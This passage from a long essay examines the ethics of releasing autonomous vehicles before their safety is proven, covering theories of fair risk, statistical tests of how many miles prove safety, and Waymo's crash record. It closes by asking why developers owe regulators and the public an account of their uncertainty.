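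Others would change the theory. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes weighing complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk given the available evidence. A road worker whom the system cannot see would then seem to have a strong complaint whether or not anyone has run the test. But a developer can't act on a risk it has no way of knowing about, and Rüger doubts that objective probabilities of this kind exist. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under, so even residents who are never hit would have a complaint.

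### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

Hansson thinks that none of the standard moral theories handles risk well. Utilitarians would minimise the expected number of deaths, which can mean sacrificing one person. In Hansson's example, a chemical factory has a gas leak, and the only person able to repair it would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Sending the repairer would cause 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas would cause 10. Hansson holds that a rational person could still refuse to send the repairer, out of fairness. About nine more expected deaths is a lot to accept for fairness to one person, but the example does show that people care how concentrated a risk is.

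A strict right not to be put at risk doesn't work either. You have a right that I not kill you, but if it covered every action with any chance of killing you, I could never drive in your town. Requiring actual consent from everyone put at risk would let any one of them veto ordinary activities like driving or lighting a coal fire.

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary driving probably meets this condition, because drivers endanger one another and all of them get to travel. A factory probably does not meet it if the neighbours bear all the health risks and receive only a small share of the profits.

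Early deployment can fail this test even when it saves far more lives than it takes. In Brad Templeton's example from the previous section, an extremely dangerous early fleet causes 99 extra deaths but brings forward a mature fleet that saves 10,500 lives, more than 100 for each one lost. Spread over about 340 million Americans, that saving reduces each person's chance of death by about 3 in 100,000. But if all 99 deaths happen in one city of two million people, the early fleet raises each resident's chance of death by about 5 in 100,000, which outweighs the reduction and leaves them worse off.

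The developer could reduce this unfairness by spreading its early operations across several cities, or by giving the test city something in return. A defender of early release could also reply that the relevant system is much larger than one fleet, since people in the test city benefit from medicines that others tested and from aircraft that became safe after other people's crashes. Hansson's condition is easy to meet if the system includes all modern technology, but difficult to meet if it includes only one company's cars.

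### When the deaths fall on different people

The problem of fairness is more obvious when deployment shifts risk from one group to another. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes automated overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects that the public would focus far more on the 10,000 children than on the 30,000 lives saved.

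That is a prediction about public opinion, and the public could be wrong. Every child would have a lower lifetime risk with the automated cars, despite a higher risk during the school years. The United States has roughly 50 million schoolchildren, so each would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying this way each year, compared with 1 in 8,500 for the average American when 40,000 people die a year. The automated cars would pose no risk to adults, so the total risk over thirteen years at school would be about 1 in 400, whereas 80 years among human drivers brings a risk of about 1 in 100.

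So unfairness to children can't fully explain what is wrong in Koopman's example. A better explanation is that all 10,000 deaths have the same cause. The developers know about the hazard, rather than merely being uncertain about safety, and they could stop operating the cars near schools until they had fixed it. Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and counts crashes caused by a specific design fault among them.

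The unfairness is more serious when people can never leave the group that bears the risk. Koopman also imagines that wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk of death while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. Human drivers killed 7,522 American pedestrians in 2022. Tripling that gives about 22,600 deaths, far fewer than the current total of 40,000 road deaths, but a pedestrian who can never afford a ride would face the higher risk for life.

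Programming could have a similar effect. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey describes an automated car on a cliff road that meets a bus in its lane. If the car stays in its lane, there is about a 90% chance that the bus driver will swerve and go over the cliff with 30 passengers. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its single occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. A car that always put its occupant first would stay in its lane, resulting in about 28 expected deaths. Berkey expects the first owners of such cars to be relatively wealthy, so protecting occupants would shift danger onto poorer people in ordinary vehicles. Berkey concludes that no company should be the first to sell a car programmed this way, although its competitors could probably follow if one did.

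Koopman and Widen point out that risk can also move between generations of road users. Accepting losses now to save more lives later moves risk from future road users to present ones. Anyone who supports doing this but objects to risk transfer in general has to explain why this case is different.

### Several limits instead of one total

Koopman and Widen would stop treating safety as a single number. They propose that an automated vehicle should meet six kinds of requirement at once:

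- it has a positive risk balance
- it does not transfer risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups
- it almost never drives in a way that would count as negligent in a human
- its developer follows the industry's own safety standards
- it satisfies regulators about each specific danger, as well as the average
- its developer deals with ethical concerns such as openness and who takes the blame.

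One could instead combine these in a weighted total, for example by counting a pedestrian's death as twice as bad as a passenger's. Koopman objects that a developer could then offset a failure in one area with success in another, such as using the lives saved by better airbags to excuse running red lights. Koopman and Widen note that the law doesn't excuse a person's homicide because they have saved 1,000 lives.

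Koopman borrows the alternative from Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". Decision-makers set a minimum for each requirement and accept any design that meets all the minimums. People in a sealed room need both air and water, and extra air will not help them if they have no water. Once a car meets every minimum, Koopman sees no reason to delay it until it is perfect.

This approach can lead to more deaths. A car that would save thousands of people but kill a few more cyclists fails one requirement, and some of those thousands will die if it stays off the road until the developer fixes the problem. Koopman accepts that the public may at first prefer a car that saves somewhat fewer lives but meets the other requirements. His rule reduces the conflict a little by forbidding only a "substantive" increase in risk to an identifiable group. Someone still has to decide what counts as substantive,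 and Koopman would give the people affected a say.

### Treating release as an experiment

If a developer releases a system partly to find out how dangerous it is, the developer is experimenting on the public. Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argues that society should judge new technologies as experiments. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog, introduces the idea by comparing the iPhone with a new cancer drug. Nobody could foresee how smartphones would affect society, yet Apple could start selling them without the decade of trials a drug company would have needed.

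Van de Poel derives 16 conditions for a responsible experiment from four principles of medical ethics.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. The experimenters monitor the effects while respecting privacy, contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, and are able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They expand it deliberately, keep it flexible enough to avoid locking society in, and do not weaken society's ability to recover from shocks. |
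| Do good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits, and it is clear who is responsible for what. |
| Respect autonomy | The people exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. A democratically legitimate body has approved it. |
| Be just | Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or benefit particularly from it. Risks and benefits are fairly distributed. The experimenters reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it. |

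Templeton's dangerous early car fails the first condition if the company could learn the same things with a safety driver in the car. Even with a much safer robotaxi, the right to withdraw is hard to exercise, because a pedestrian can escape the experiment only by avoiding the streets where the cars run. Approval by an elected city council may be the nearest substitute for the informed consent that medical researchers obtain from each patient. Telling people that they are part of an experiment is much easier, and a developer can do it without delaying release.

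### Three replies

Defenders of early release can answer that the victims of delay are as real as those of an early robotaxi, and just as impossible to name in advance. This reply would persuade an ex post contractualist who accepts Endörfer's tie-breaker. But most people think it is worse for a company to kill people by releasing a dangerous car than to fail to save them by waiting. That distinction matters less for a regulator that delays release, because it prevents others from saving lives. It also matters much less if the car is already safer than the human drivers it replaces.

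They can also point out that ordinary drivers endanger strangers without asking them. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, observe that philosophers usually treat the risk of driving as obviously acceptable, and would reject any theory that forbade it. But Bhargava and Berkey think driving is acceptable only because we have no safer way of getting around. They argue that you must not use a means that is significantly riskier to others when a safer one is as available, as effective and about as cheap. They suggest that even a 5% or 10% increase in the risk of death or serious injury to a large population would be significant.

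Bhargava and Berkey use this principle against human drivers, arguing that once automated cars are safer and just as easy to obtain, driving yourself will be as wrong as driving drunk is now. But the principle also counts against a robotaxi that is more dangerous than a human driver, because the passenger could take an ordinary taxi. The developer could answer that its purpose is to learn, and that an ordinary taxi doesn't help with that. It would then have to show that it had no safer way of learning, which is also van de Poel's first condition. The comparison with ordinary driving therefore mainly helps developers whose cars are about as safe as human drivers.

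Finally, strict rules could prevent most innovation. On Endörfer's version of the ex post view, a harm is foreseeable when somebody is almost certain to suffer it. In a city of two million, a risk of about 1 in two million per person is roughly enough. Delivery vans would exceed that risk, and a new tram line might too. Endörfer accepts much of this, and suggests that perhaps we shouldn't route aircraft over people's homes or let construction begin if we can expect a builder to die. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford thinks that avoiding every such risk to people who don't benefit would be extremely burdensome.

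Even so, Endörfer's view could allow small trials. If human drivers cause one death every 74 million miles, a car twice as dangerous that drives a million miles has only about a 1.4% chance of causing an extra death. No death is foreseeable, so an ex post contractualist could discount the risk and permit the trial. But contractualists judge general rules rather than single decisions. If the rule lets every company run such a trial in every city, a few hundred trials will make an extra death almost certain.

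## Can the trade-off be tested before the system is released?

The moral arguments about early release all rely on numbers, such as 20 extra deaths a year in one city or a mature fleet that arrives a year sooner. A real developer has to estimate these numbers, and it can try to measure how dangerous its system is now by running it. But it cannot measure how many lives early release will save later, because that would mean comparing the outcomes of early and later release, and only one of them can be observed.

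### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The obvious way to test whether a driverless car is as safe as a human driver is to drive it and count the deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles that would take.

They first imagined a car that kills nobody during the test, because this gives the smallest possible answer. Suppose *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, so that *R* = 1 − *F* is the chance of getting through that mile without one. If every mile carries the same risk, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is *R*ⁿ. A clean record is good evidence only if a car as dangerous as a human driver would be unlikely to achieve it by luck. For a confidence level *C* of 95%, the chance of such luck must be no more than 5%:

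*R*ⁿ = 1 − *C*, and therefore *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *R*, the chance of driving a mile without a death, is 0.9999999891. Dividing ln(0.05), about −3, by ln(*R*), about −0.0000000109, gives an *n* of about 275 million. Cars would have to drive that many miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

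One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. A developer could shorten the test by accepting less confidence. At the 50% confidence level the car industry sometimes uses for components, the test would take only 64 million miles without a death, but a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would have an even chance of passing.

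A car that passes is probably no worse than a human driver, but the developer still doesn't know its actual death rate. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of deaths counted. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, a developer needs to count (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

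A safer car's death rate is harder to measure because it causes fewer deaths. A car ten times safer than a person would need about 88 billion miles to produce 96 deaths. Showing that a very safe car beats a human driver is easier. A car 80% safer than a person has about a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, compared with 5% for a car only as safe as a person. Slightly safer cars are the hardest to judge. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a car 10% safer than a human driver, which could be released under RAND's most permissive policy, needs about 22 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it is safer.

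Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are about 70 times as common. Roughly four million miles without an injury would show that a self-driving car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

Before release, self-driving test cars have safety drivers, who prevent many of the crashes that the test is supposed to count. Safety drivers in California made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in about 3.7 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or one every 23 miles (Goodall, 2021, *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*). Engineers can work out afterwards what the car would have done without the takeover, but only by relying on a simulation. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever methods developers invented.

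### Old miles and new software

The formula assumes that each mile is a separate trial with the same risk. This isn't true of driverless fleets, because every car runs much the same software and the company keeps changing it. A company that drives 275 million miles on 40 versions of its software has run 40 tests that are each too short.

Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because smaller groups would give its comparisons less statistical power. It notes that studies of automatic braking also combine data from several manufacturers. It uses separate checks to decide whether each new version is safe. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect, but it can hide a bad update. If one version tripled Waymo's injury rate for five million miles, it would add about seven injury crashes to a total of roughly 180, an increase that would be hard to notice.

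A shared fault can also affect every car at once. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, appeared to shut down in Wuhan in April 2026. Cars stopped across the city, including on freeways, which seems to have caused several crashes. Two months earlier, Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles. That mileage was little help in predicting the shutdown, because a failure of the whole service is a single event, however many cars are on the road.

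Evidence from earlier cities is also weaker when a system moves to a new one. By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 260 million driverless miles elsewhere but only 8.6 million in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about two crashes with serious injuries over those 8.6 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time. The difference was already clear for crashes with injuries of any kind, since Waymo had about seven and human drivers would have had about 56.

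Small samples can also make a fleet look worse than it is. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute study described earlier, found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, and it reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

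Waymo's comparison leaves out some driving conditions. None of its five areas gets much snow, and the company excludes freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to the fleet's dependence on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

### Safer than which driver?

The safety of human drivers, against which autonomous cars are compared, changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the American road death rate rose from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people drove more recklessly on emptier roads. A car 10% safer than human drivers in the later period would have a rate of about 1.23, which is worse than the human rate in the earlier period.

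The average also includes drivers who would be poor models. Goodall observes that a car that crashes at the average rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". To find a better standard, Goodall used a study that filmed more than 3,500 volunteers in their own cars. Alert, sober, rested and careful driving made up 18.7% of the driving but 12.3% of the crashes. A driver who always behaved that way would have 13.5 crashes per million miles instead of 20.2, or 33% fewer.

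Nearly all of that improvement came from drivers paying attention. Removing drunk driving alone lowered the rate only from 20.2 to 20.1. But the study counted very minor bumps, and alcohol matters far more for deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that it was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Using sober drivers as the standard would therefore change a comparison of deaths much more than a comparison of all crashes.

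Public opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Goodall reviews a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, from which the researchers judged that an automated car became tolerable when it was 75–80% safer than human drivers. In another survey, 81% of respondents thought they drove more safely than the median driver, and two thirds wanted an automated car to be safer than themselves. People who rate their own driving so highly may not consider a car safe enough if it only matches the average driver.

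Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas where it operates, because it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic. That comparison is right for finding out whether total harm is falling, but a passenger deciding whether to drive home sober or take a robotaxi needs a comparison with sober drivers. The choice of comparison matters most for a car that is 10% or 20% better than the average driver, since that car could easily be worse than a careful driver.

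### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Waymo's lead is much larger than that. Its newest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
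|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Teoh and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. Companies must report very minor collisions to the federal government, but human drivers often don't tell the police about minor crashes. The three researchers therefore read the reports and kept only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 159 of 736 crashes. The full set included crashes of other companies' cars and of cars with safety drivers.

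Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 60% to 75% lower than human drivers' with 95% confidence. It had 81% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths, very close to the company's own figure for injuries. The result for cyclists was inconclusive because only three crashes involved them.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, carried out by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars with modern safety equipment, so that equipment can't explain much of the difference.

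Robotaxis are often empty, so they have fewer people inside to injure, however well they drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found injuries in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Among crashes of driverless cars with someone inside, the figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates.

Jang's analysis starts from crashes that already happened, so it doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage is an illusion. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer, but empty cars probably still account for part of the reduction in injuries.

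None of this research is completely independent of Waymo, which supplies the mileage and writes the crash reports. When Jang used a language model to classify reports, it identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which other data indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. Jang thinks the model was following the operators' framing. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they work from the same accounts.

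Even so, in the places where they operate, Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. Several methods give this result, and the difference is too large for any one of the problems above to explain. It is not yet clear whether the cars also kill people less often.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. NBC Bay Area described a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In a second fatal crash, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and was thrown in front of another car. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports a third in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. Another vehicle had knocked a pedestrian into the path of an empty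 Waymo.

Whether two fatal crashes in 271 million miles is a good record depends on the comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. But that rate includes a collision between two cars only once, while each car's operator would count it separately. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo had only those two fatal crashes before July 2026, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would do at least that well about 43% of the time on the first comparison and about 6% on the second. The second comparison is fairer, and its result is encouraging but just short of the usual standard of proof. Waymo says it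 has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant effect on deaths.

These findings also apply only to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for its competitors, which publish little or nothing about their mileage. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts almost everything important from its crash reports, and the Chinese government publishes no crash data for China's much larger fleets.

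All this evidence came after release. In 2020, when Waymo first offered the public driverless rides in Phoenix, it drove only about 74,000 driverless miles there. Those miles were too few to show that its cars would be so much safer than human drivers.

### Simulation and earlier knowledge

Developers don't have to start from nothing. In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, Templeton rejects as incorrect RAND's claim that they need billions of miles of driving. But RAND's Kalra and Paddock meant only that miles could not be the sole evidence, and they urged developers to find other kinds.

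Simulation is the most obvious alternative. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started each one, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A company can run such a test before anyone is at risk, and repeat it for every new version.

The result depends on how accurate the reconstruction is, including its assumptions about how the other driver would have reacted. A more serious problem is that the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can reveal deaths that the software would prevent but not new ones that it would cause. A Cruise car dragged a trapped pedestrian to the side of the road, and no collection of human crashes would have led anyone to test for that.

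Bayesian methods combine new evidence with what people already believed. Suppose a car is either 80% safer than a human driver or twice as dangerous, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. The safer car would do this about 80% of the time and the dangerous one about 11% of the time, so the clean record multiplies the odds that the car is safe by about seven. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 88% confident that the car is safe. An optimist who began at 90% should now be at 98%, and a sceptic who began at 10% should be at only 44%.

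The method therefore lets a developer learn from far fewer than 275 million miles, but a developer that chooses the starting belief also largely determines the conclusion. Publishing that choice helps, as does checking whether a sceptic's starting belief would lead to a different decision.

Insurers use a related technique called credibility weighting. They combine a customer's own record with that of similar customers, and rely more on the customer's record as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this technique to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. It is a sensible way to use driving records from one city to estimate risk in another, provided that someone can judge how similar the two cities are.

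One could also use injuries to predict deaths, but there is some reason to doubt that both will fall by the same proportion. If they did, Waymo would prevent 95% of deaths, as it does serious injuries. Its total of about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths should include its two fatal crashes. If it does, two of the three killed somebody, compared with roughly one in ten comparable human crashes, though three crashes are too few to prove anything.

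### Does release make the cars safer?

The later benefits are much harder to test than the cars' present safety. The argument for early release assumes first that public use improves the cars faster than supervised testing would. Waymo's record offers little support for this. Jang cites a study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million driverless miles, and after 271 million miles the reduction is only slightly larger, at 82%.

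That doesn't prove that the cars stopped improving. The later figure includes the early miles, the researchers changed their method of comparison, and Waymo has expanded into new and perhaps harder areas. It may have used its improvements to drive in more places instead of crashing less. Teoh and colleagues found that its crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the fall could easily be chance. The record does show that most of the safety advantage existed before the fleet was large.

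Templeton expects steady progress because engineers can fix each mistake in every car, but he admits that fixing software tends to break it in surprising ways. A crash in Scottsdale in November 2025 may be an example. A teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of what happened when Cruise's car moved. If so, that change made the Scottsdale accident worse.

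### Do late starters catch up?

Templeton also assumes in his figures that starting a year later means finishing a year later. He thinks a later start is unlikely to lead to faster growth, but concedes that nobody has been able to test this. We can't find out, for example, how quickly smartphones would have spread if companies had launched them four years later.

Waymo's city-by-city rollout comes closest to such an experiment. Waymo started driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. By June 2026, the later cities had nearly caught up, with 82 million driverless miles in San Francisco and 67 million in Los Angeles, compared with 92 million in Phoenix.

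This suggests that a city can start late without falling permanently behind. But Waymo applied what it had learned in Phoenix to the other two cities, so this doesn't show that the whole world could do the same. If every city had waited until 2023, Los Angeles might have grown as slowly as Phoenix did at first.

By Templeton's figures, about 875 more people die if the mature fleet arrives one month later, nearly nine times the 100 whom his dangerous early fleet kills. A developer could count those 100 deaths as they happened, but would have to guess the larger number, because nobody can predict the end of a ten-year expansion to within a month.

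RAND's scenarios are no easier to check. In its early-release scenario, consumers bought cars in 2020 that were 10% safer than human drivers. The actual rollout started much smaller, with much safer cars. Between March and June 2026, Waymo's total rose from just over 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026) to 271 million, a pace of about 200 million miles a year. Human drivers would have been in only about six fatal crashes over those 271 million miles, so Waymo can't have prevented more than that. Almost all of the 1.1 million lives in RAND's scenario would be saved in years still to come, and we can't know whether releasing a worse car to everyone in 2020 would have saved more.

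### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

Even if early release saves lives, another measure might save more. Automatic emergency braking is a good comparison because it already exists. Waymo estimates that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. If every car had it, total crashes would fall by about 12%. Driverless cars that prevent 80% of crashes would have to do about 16% of all driving to achieve the same reduction, more than two thousand times what Waymo drives now.

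Rear-end crashes kill fewer people than many other kinds, so braking would prevent a smaller share of deaths. Mature driverless cars could eventually prevent far more. Comparing the two properly would require the cost per life saved, which nobody can calculate for driverless cars without knowing when they will become common.

Waymo answers that society doesn't have to choose, since private investors pay for its cars. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the money would otherwise go into brakes. It is less persuasive when governments spend money on driverless cars, or when regulators have to decide which safety technology to spend their time on.

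### What happened after the crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its tests in the state, and in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora. Teoh and colleagues count Herzberg's death and a 2023 crash involving a Cruise car as the two crashes that reduced public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

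These cases are good evidence that one crash can end a company's programme, but much weaker evidence that one can stop an industry. Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, in 2020. It also drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024, after Cruise had withdrawn from the city. It is also hard to separate the public's reaction to Cruise's crash from its reaction to the company's concealment.

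Templeton thinks the response to a crash depends heavily on the victim, and the death of a child would be the worst case. That hasn't happened, but in January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators opened an inquiry, and Waymo's fleet kept growing. Templeton also notes that several people had died while using Tesla's Autopilot, with no apparent effect on sales.

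The Tempe crash may still have caused a delay, even though the industry survived. If Uber had remained a competitor, robotaxis might have spread sooner, or Uber's cars might have killed more people and provoked much stricter rules. A one-month delay across the country would be too short to detect in this history, but on Templeton's figures it would matter more than all the early deaths.

### Releasing in stages

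A developer can't test the whole trade-off before release, but it can make the release a better test by starting small and deciding in advance what would make it stop. Suppose human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's combined benchmark for its five areas. A company could let its fleet drive three million miles, stop at the sixth injury crash, and expand only if the fleet finished with five or fewer.

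A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 3% chance of passing, while one with Waymo's record would have about a 98% chance. A fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would typically have its sixth crash after about 800,000 miles. If it also killed people at twice the usual rate, the chance that anyone had died by then would be less than 2%.

The company has to set the rule for expanding before the test starts. If it checked the figures every week and expanded as soon as they looked good, a dangerous fleet would pass much more often. It also has to count every injury, including those it blames on other drivers, and repeat the test after a major software change or a move to a very different city.

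Later stages could test for rarer harms. About 14 million miles without a serious injury would show that the fleet causes serious injuries no more often than human drivers do. The same test for deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles, and by then the fleet would be large. Small stages also miss faults that appear only in large fleets. For example, a dozen robotaxis would not have overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

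Outsiders can check such a test only if they know how far the cars have driven. Teoh and colleagues want companies to be required to report their mileage every month, broken down by location and by whether anyone was supervising the car. Kalra and Paddock want regulators to write rules that change as the evidence grows, so that they can approve a small fleet without deciding in advance whether to allow a large one.

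Staged release can also test some of the claims about later benefits. A company could keep safety drivers in part of its fleet and compare how many new faults it finds per million miles with and without them. If it found just as many with the drivers, it would learn nothing extra by removing them, and it would lose one of its main reasons for releasing early.

Several cities could also agree to let robotaxis in at dates chosen by lot. Researchers could then compare how quickly the service grew in each city, how many people were hurt, and how residents felt about the service after a crash. Comparing the cities where Waymo already operates would be less reliable, because the company chose where to start. But the cities that started last would get cars that engineers had already improved in the earlier cities, so the experiment would not show what would be lost if every city started later.

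## Why would a developer owe others an account of what it does not know?

A developer that releases its system in careful stages, and stops as soon as too many people get hurt, still has doubts that nobody outside the company knows about, such as how the system will behave in untested conditions. There are four main arguments that it should share these doubts. They differ in whom the sharing is meant to protect and in how easily a developer can avoid the duty.

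### Consent to a risk

Medicine has the most developed rules for telling people about risks. In 1959, 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury had a back operation, fell from his hospital bed the next day and soon became paralysed from the waist down. His surgeon had not told him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable patient would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to go ahead. A patient who doesn't know about a serious risk has not really agreed to the operation.

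The same reasoning applies to uncertainty. Suppose an operation is so new that the risk of paralysis could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. A patient who would accept a well-measured risk of 1% might prefer to wait for better figures, or to have an older operation instead. A surgeon who hides the uncertainty takes that choice away.

Passengers in a driverless car are in much the same position as patients, but nobody asks bystanders for their consent. In 2019, on the blog where he later published *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022), Koopman asked whether it was acceptable to test on "unconsenting human subjects". He thought companies were arguably doing so wherever the government had not explicitly permitted road tests.

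Telling pedestrians about a danger does not mean they have accepted it, and many would refuse if they could. The hosts of Tech Refactored, a University of Nebraska podcast, cited a survey in which 51.9% of Nebraskans said they were not comfortable sharing the road with driverless vehicles.

Disclosure helps bystanders more when someone else decides on their behalf. A city council must know the risks before its approval can stand in for residents' consent, just as a parent must before agreeing to a child's operation. But this works only if the people deciding represent the people at risk. Widen complained on the podcast that companies in Pennsylvania and elsewhere had worked with legislators from rural counties, where little testing would happen, to pass state laws overriding local rules. Even if a state legislature is fully informed, its approval is a poor substitute for city residents' consent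 if most of its members represent people who will never encounter the cars.

Consent therefore gives users a strong claim to be told about a developer's doubts, and gives bystanders a claim to have their representatives told. If nobody has given permission on bystanders' behalf, a warning does not substitute for that permission.

### Saying that a system is safe

The philosopher Paul Grice listed rules that people assume others follow in conversation. One is "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." When an engineer says a bridge is safe, people assume somebody has checked. A developer that calls its car safe without good evidence therefore misleads people about what it knows, even if the car turns out to be safe.

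Koopman describes a company that deploys a vehicle because its staff are smart, have worked hard and are convinced that it will save lives. He also asks whether 20% statistical confidence that a car is no more dangerous than a human driver would be enough. Even if that were enough to justify releasing the car, its developer could not honestly announce that it was as safe as a human driver.

Accurate figures can mislead in the same way. Widen recalled Tesla comparing 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles in its cars with a national average of 1.1. Tesla's cars were newer than average and the driving conditions were not comparable, so even if both figures were right, they were no reason to credit the software for the lower rate.

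This argument may apply even to a developer that says nothing, since people may take the deployment itself as a sign that the car is safe. Widen argued that a company learns almost nothing extra by testing without a safety driver, since the fault appears either way and the driver only prevents the crash. He thought companies removed the driver because investors took an empty driver's seat as a sign of confidence. If he is right, these companies benefit from what people infer from the empty seat, and they should correct any false impression it gives.

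### People who can stop the system

Regulators, courts and elected officials can learn about crashes from police reports, but before a crash, the developer's doubts are often their best guide to what might go wrong. If the developer keeps those doubts to itself, others cannot hold it accountable until somebody is hurt.

This matters more when regulators have few powers of their own. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) describes American driverless vehicle companies as essentially self-regulated, because no federal rules define when a vehicle is safe enough. California regulates automated vehicles, but when Widen spoke, Tesla classified its "Full Self-Driving" software as driver assistance, which kept it outside those rules. Widen and Koopman believed the software was attempting a higher level of automation and wasn't very good at it. A regulator that accepts a company's own label may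 not realise it has a decision to make.

Tesla also did not tell regulators that it had programmed its cars to roll slowly through some stop signs. Widen did not think the idea was necessarily absurd, since police tolerate some rule-breaking and a car that follows every law can surprise human drivers. But he thought Tesla should have told California what it wanted to do and why, and been willing to hear that it was wrong.

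Accountability doesn't always require publication. A regulator can use a confidential list of software weaknesses that would help criminals if it were public. But where no regulator can act before release, a confidential report to one achieves little, because the company answers only to the public, through elections, protests and customers' choices.

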